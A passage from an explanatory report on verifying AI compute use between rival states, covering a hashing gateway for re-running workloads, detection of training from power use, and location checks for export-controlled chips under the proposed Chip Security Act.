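- Two *random number generators*, one supplied by each side, determine what the warden writes. Each generator commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
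- A *hash processor* computes the hashes and sends them to the verifier over a separate fibre.
- *Optical splitters*, simple components that divide a beam of light between two fibres, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends.

The splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and let the verifier confirm that nobody has altered them. The two sides don't need a processor that they both trust. This is the design's main advantage, because rival states cannot reliably prove to each other that a complex chip has no hidden functions.

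Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The main running cost they estimate is storage. In the worst case, with a separate hash for every token, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year for the verifier to store. The operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of messages, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce the expense.

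Hashing many tokens together also protects customers' privacy. If each hash covered one token and no unpredictable data, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and use them to look up each token of an answer. Even if each hash covered several tokens, a single specialised chip could uncover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would prevent this.

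The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce an answer exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would total 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This is the worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the operator controlling all the outputs. An operator who signalled by faking hardware failures could send only about one kilobit a day.

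The device also can't detect a route that bypasses it. Inspectors would have to look for extra cables, hidden radios, and attempts to send signals through power lines or heat. They would need to make the same checks at the facility that re-runs the work. The device doesn't limit secret messages coming in, either, or stop a hidden computation whose useful result is only a few bits long, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The verifier would need compute accounting or taps inside the data centre to catch such a computation.

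### Why exact re-running is difficult

A data centre can honestly run the same model on the same prompt twice and get different answers. Chips round their results as they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which fast software lets vary. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects every token after it. In some mixture-of-experts models, the expert that handles a token can also depend on which other requests are in the batch.

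Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles for inference and suggest a remedy for each. For example, the operator could record the settings behind every random choice. The facility could re-run whole batches and use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids most rounding. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that many inference programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. DeepSeek has released software that keeps results the same even when the batch changes, apparently with little loss of speed.

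The operator would therefore have to log the batch, software version and chip arrangement used for each answer. The verifier would also need the same type of chip, possibly one designed in the rival country. Software that imitates the chip would avoid this, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it could cost about 10,000 times as much to run.

Checking a training run is harder. The facility would re-run random stretches between saved copies of the weights. An operator could try to fool it with specially made data, or with code that appears to train the model but copies in weights prepared earlier. One defence is to make the starting weights and the order of the data random in a way the verifier can confirm. Another is to test whether each saved copy has memorised the text it was just trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent. Random ordering also doesn't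 suit reinforcement learning that trains a model on its own latest attempts, so this type of training is especially hard to check.

Even a reliable method of re-running needs somewhere to do it. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

### What exists so far

The basic components of the gateway are ordinary products, but nobody has built the whole system or tried to break it.

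| Component | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and hash functions | In everyday use |
| Fast network taps | In use elsewhere, for example at the German stock exchange |
| Devices that rewrite or re-time packets | Tested at more than 100 Gb/s for other purposes |
| Complete gateway | Designed, with a software simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s |
| Taps on all traffic among chips | Proposed |
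| Re-running facility that rival states trust | Proposed |

The 40 GB/s in the worst-case estimate is about 8,000 times the simulation's speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close this gap, because existing devices already do similar work at high speed.

### Guessing the work from power use or traffic patterns

In *workload classification*, the verifier measures something from outside, such as power use, and judges whether the chips are training a model, without re-running any of the work. During ordinary training, power use rises and falls in a regular pattern, because the chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging gradients. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern.

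Three recent studies tested this at different scales. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, such as temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU.

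| Study | Result overall or without disguise | Result with the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of training in five-minute samples | As low as 27% in five-minute samples, but at least 87% over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Classified 97% of work correctly | Detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Classified 98.2% of work correctly | Classified 43% to 87% correctly |

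These signals are weaker against an uncooperative operator, who controls the schedule and can mix training with other work or vary the length of each step. A classifier learns from known examples, so a new way of disguising training may defeat it. The chips' own readings also pass through the operator's software, which could forge them or replay old ones. An outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

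Disguise makes training less efficient, though. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, their most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. A company might find that too expensive, but a state with spare chips might accept it.

The data-centre results need the most caution because they come from simulated power readings. The simulation assumes training steps of roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds, but Llama 3.1 405B's steps took 6.2 seconds, so a real verifier would have to look for slower rhythms too. Overlapping the gradient exchange with arithmetic would probably make the dips in power smaller. The 1% false-alarm rate used for five-minute samples would produce about three false alarms a day at each data centre, so Kimpson and colleagues apply a stricter test to a full day of readings.

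Network traffic also has recognisable patterns. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) explains that encryption hides the content of packets but not their size, direction or timing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a test that used such patterns to identify, with 97.7% accuracy, the language model behind a conversation. That test involved ordinary use of AI services, not an operator trying to hide a training run. The gateway's warden imposes a steady packet schedule, which would remove much of the information in the timing.

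Classification works better for a cloud company checking its customers than for a state checking a rival, because the customers don't control the hardware or its readings. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a company can already make a rough guess at a customer's workload from its billing data, since a customer who rents many chips on a fast network is more likely to be training a large model.

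Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse to fully meet any of their verification goals, because it can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Hashes tie the operator to a specific model and specific data, so changing either causes a mismatch. Disguising power use, by contrast, only makes the signal less clear.

### Watching the public internet

Rahman expects governments to achieve very little by monitoring internet traffic for undeclared training sites that exchange gradients, because most traffic is encrypted and an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes. Rahman estimates that a run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could use sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, each with less than 40 Mb/s of traffic. For comparison, Rahman cites an average upload speed of 57 Mb/s for American household connections. The sites could also vary their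 traffic or send it through intermediaries without slowing the training.

Innocent users outnumber such sites. Rahman's cheapest design for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over connections of 100 Mb/s has 34 sites. If a government monitored 100 million connections with a test that wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would have 100,000 false leads to investigate.

Electricity use may be a better clue. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a site with 16 H100s draws about 20 times as much power as a typical household, day and night. Electricity records could therefore rule out homes and reveal a stand-alone site in a commercial building. A site that shares a meter with a larger business is harder to find. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the search would take about as many inspections as the American workplace safety agency carries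 out, roughly 30,000 a year. A government could do that at home, but would need a rival country's consent to read meters and inspect buildings there.

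## Checking where chips are from signal delay

Latency can also be evidence of where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server quickly must be close to it. Better methods for training over slow links weaken a cap on bandwidth but not this check. The United States may soon accept the check as one way to satisfy a new export rule.

The rule is meant to catch smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled GPUs into China in one year, though the true number could be from tens of thousands to a million.

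### The distance calculation

The check has four steps:

1. A *landmark server*, whose location the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.
4. It converts the time that has passed into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

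If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is within 1,500 km. If the signal travelled only through fibre, at 200 km per millisecond, the chip is within 1,000 km. The 10 ms also includes the time the chip spends signing, so the true distance is shorter.

The operator can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time. Another computer near the server can't answer for the chip unless it has the chip's key.

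The signal delay to one server places the chip within a circle on the map, and the delay to a second narrows the area to the overlap of two circles. If the servers are 1,200 km apart and the delays show that the chip is within 1,000 km of each, it must be in an area 800 km wide and 1,600 km long.

Network delays from detours and queues make the circles larger. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. A slow reply therefore proves very little about where a chip is. But delays can't make a chip look closer than it is, so a fast reply still rules out everywhere outside the circle.

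### Showing that a chip is not in China

Finding a chip that could be anywhere is hard. IAPS recommends starting with an easier task, which is to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. It uses measured delays to a server in Osaka to compare two chips that a Japanese company has bought:

- One chip is in Tokyo, and its signal takes 4.665 ms each way. At the speed of light in fibre, it is within 933 km of Osaka, so it is very unlikely to be in China.
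- A smuggler has moved the other to Shanghai. Its signal takes 24.24 ms each way, which puts it within 4,848 km. That circle includes much of China, so the verifier can't clear the chip and should investigate.

The result depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the first circle's radius grows to 1,400 km and just reaches Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. The verifier would then need a server nearer to Tokyo to clear the honest chip. In IAPS's trials with real delays, assuming the vacuum speed seemed likely to leave honest chips uncleared in perhaps more than half of cases.

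A verifier can narrow the area where a chip might be by estimating distance from the usual delays in each region. A later, unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a method in which the servers first send signals to one another over known distances to learn how delay relates to distance locally. Each server then measures the delay to the chip about 20 times and uses the shortest result. Published experiments using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States located devices other than AI chips to within about 100 km.

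That is accurate enough for most countries, but not near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a server in Gdansk would need the chip to sign the number and reply within 1 ms, which is about how long light in fibre takes to travel there and back. GPS is far more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

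IAPS estimated that several dozen servers, most of them in cities near China and Russia, would be enough to cover the world, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Estimates have since risen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives up to $1 million for the chips' software and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The server range matches a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even the highest server estimate would be only $12.50 per chip per year if the system tracked a million chips.

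The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s, using Google Cloud servers. This shows that existing chips can take part, but not that the system can handle millions of chips or withstand cheating. Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of tracking as highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years.

### Ways to cheat

The table compares the two distance limits with an estimate based on usual delays.

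| Method of cheating | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed | Estimate from usual delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the answers | Fails | Fails | Can work |
| Using a direct private fibre | Fails | Fails | Can work |
| Using a radio or satellite link | Fails | Can work | Can work |
| Taking over landmark servers | Can work | Can work | Can work |
| Copying the chip's key | Works | Works | Works |

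*Delaying the answers* only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so a verifier who uses a strict limit will not clear the chip. If the verifier instead estimates the location, an operator can shift the estimate by delaying the answers to some servers more than others. IAPS cites an experiment in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of going undetected.

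*A direct private fibre* is faster than the public internet, so it can make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose signals in a region usually take twice as long as they would through a straight fibre. A server that assumes this delay would convert a 10 ms round trip to a distance of 500 km, but a chip 1,000 km away on a direct line could respond just as fast. IAPS treats rented dark fibre as a serious threat, and estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk costs roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Private fibre can't cause this error if the distance limit already assumes straight fibre. With a perfect line from Shanghai to Osaka, the circle of possible locations for the second chip would shrink from a radius of 4,848 km to 1,360 km and would still include Shanghai.

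Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, though converting the signal at each end takes time. A distant chip could therefore use them to appear closer than a fibre connection would allow. Only a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum completely rules this out, but a limit based on the speed of light in fibre would clear more chips whose locations were reported truthfully. A verifier has to choose between the two.

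*Taking over landmark servers* lets an attacker report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the servers moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Servers in China would locate chips there more precisely, but the Chinese authorities could easily gain access to them.

### Keeping the key secret

An operator who copied a chip's key could put the copy in another device in a permitted country and have that device answer the server. Even the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum would then give the wrong result, because the server would be measuring the distance to the other device.

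Recent NVIDIA chips store their keys in hardware as part of *confidential computing*, a set of features that protect data while a chip is using it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that NVIDIA didn't design these features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might be able to read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip, which would probably deter a small reseller but not necessarily a government.

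The computer around the chip is another weak point. A GPU usually can't exchange network messages by itself, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays them. The system has to let that processor pass on signed answers without letting it copy the signing key or produce answers itself.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Each challenge changes the conditions of the race, so an operator can't replay an old result. In a test on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

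Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, though, so a variation of just 1%, or 29 ms, would create an uncertainty equal to 2,900 km of fibre. An operator who found a way to run the program slightly faster could move the chip and still answer on time. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that the results stay the same as a chip ages, warms up or moves to another building.

### NVIDIA's software

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to locate its chips, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Customers could choose whether to install it. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the software measures delays to servers that NVIDIA runs, and that an NVIDIA official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location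 services. It would work first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that NVIDIA was considering support for the two previous generations.

Optional software is of little use against smugglers, who can choose not to install it. But on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

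### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

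Delay checks are optional under the bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version for the House defence bill, would also accept regular on-site audits, or statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. The department could choose different methods for different regions and buyers. Companies might have to report any chip whose location the chosen method failed to confirm. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or new hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

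Reuters reported that an early plan by Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the department six months to write the rules. Huizenga's version allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the longer deadlines and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them.

Audits can fail even without such warning. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, after shipping the real ones to China. Inspectors could detect such dummies by requiring each server to sign a challenge, which a dummy can't do.

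The bill is close to becoming law. In early December 2026, Senator Tim Scott backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed, though Congress still had to pass the defence bill. The other measures include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict the equipment used to make advanced chips.

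### Objections from industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's own software is better evidence that the basic method is feasible, but "untested" is still a fair description of a system covering millions of chips whose owners may cheat.

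A second objection is that foreign buyers might distrust chips that report to an American server and buy from Huawei instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials could tell whether chips stayed where they were sent. Under Huizenga's text, the department would consider looser controls for chips with such checks, but wouldn't have to adopt any.

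Chinese regulators have asked NVIDIA whether location checks could be used for monitoring, and NVIDIA denies that its chips allow any hidden access. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing also condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill.

The delay check shows the server roughly where the chip is but reveals none of the data the chip is processing. NVIDIA's software also tracks how the chips are performing, however, and Huizenga's text would let the US government keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. How much privacy owners lose therefore depends more on the software and records than on the check itself. Some secure data centres have no internet connection, and their owners would have to open one or prove the location in another way.

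### What the check can and can't show

Location checks are most useful alongside a chip registry. If the registry lists a chip in Malaysia and a server there gets a fast answer from the chip, the entry is probably right. A smuggler faking the location by manipulating delays would need chips registered near their real location, and getting those is much harder than moving chips from anywhere in the world.

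A registry also lets the verifier notice when a chip fails to answer, because it lists which chips should. Some failures are normal. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year, or nine in every 2,000. If 200 chips from one shipment of 2,000 stopped answering in the same week, ordinary faults would be an unlikely explanation, though a network failure might be the cause. Chips can't answer while in transit or in a warehouse, so a verifier would also need to set a deadline for each chip's first answer.

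The check is much less useful for enforcing rules about clusters, because even an accurate result covers an area with room for many data centres, and two chips in the same building may not be connected. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests other tests for whether chips are together, such as setting a puzzle that only a large group of chips in one place could solve in time, or having the chips confirm one another's identities.

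Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or for whom. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check. The checks don't work on chips without a suitable key, including many older ones, and foreign chip makers have no duty to add the feature. Smuggled chips that were never in the registry would not show up as missing.
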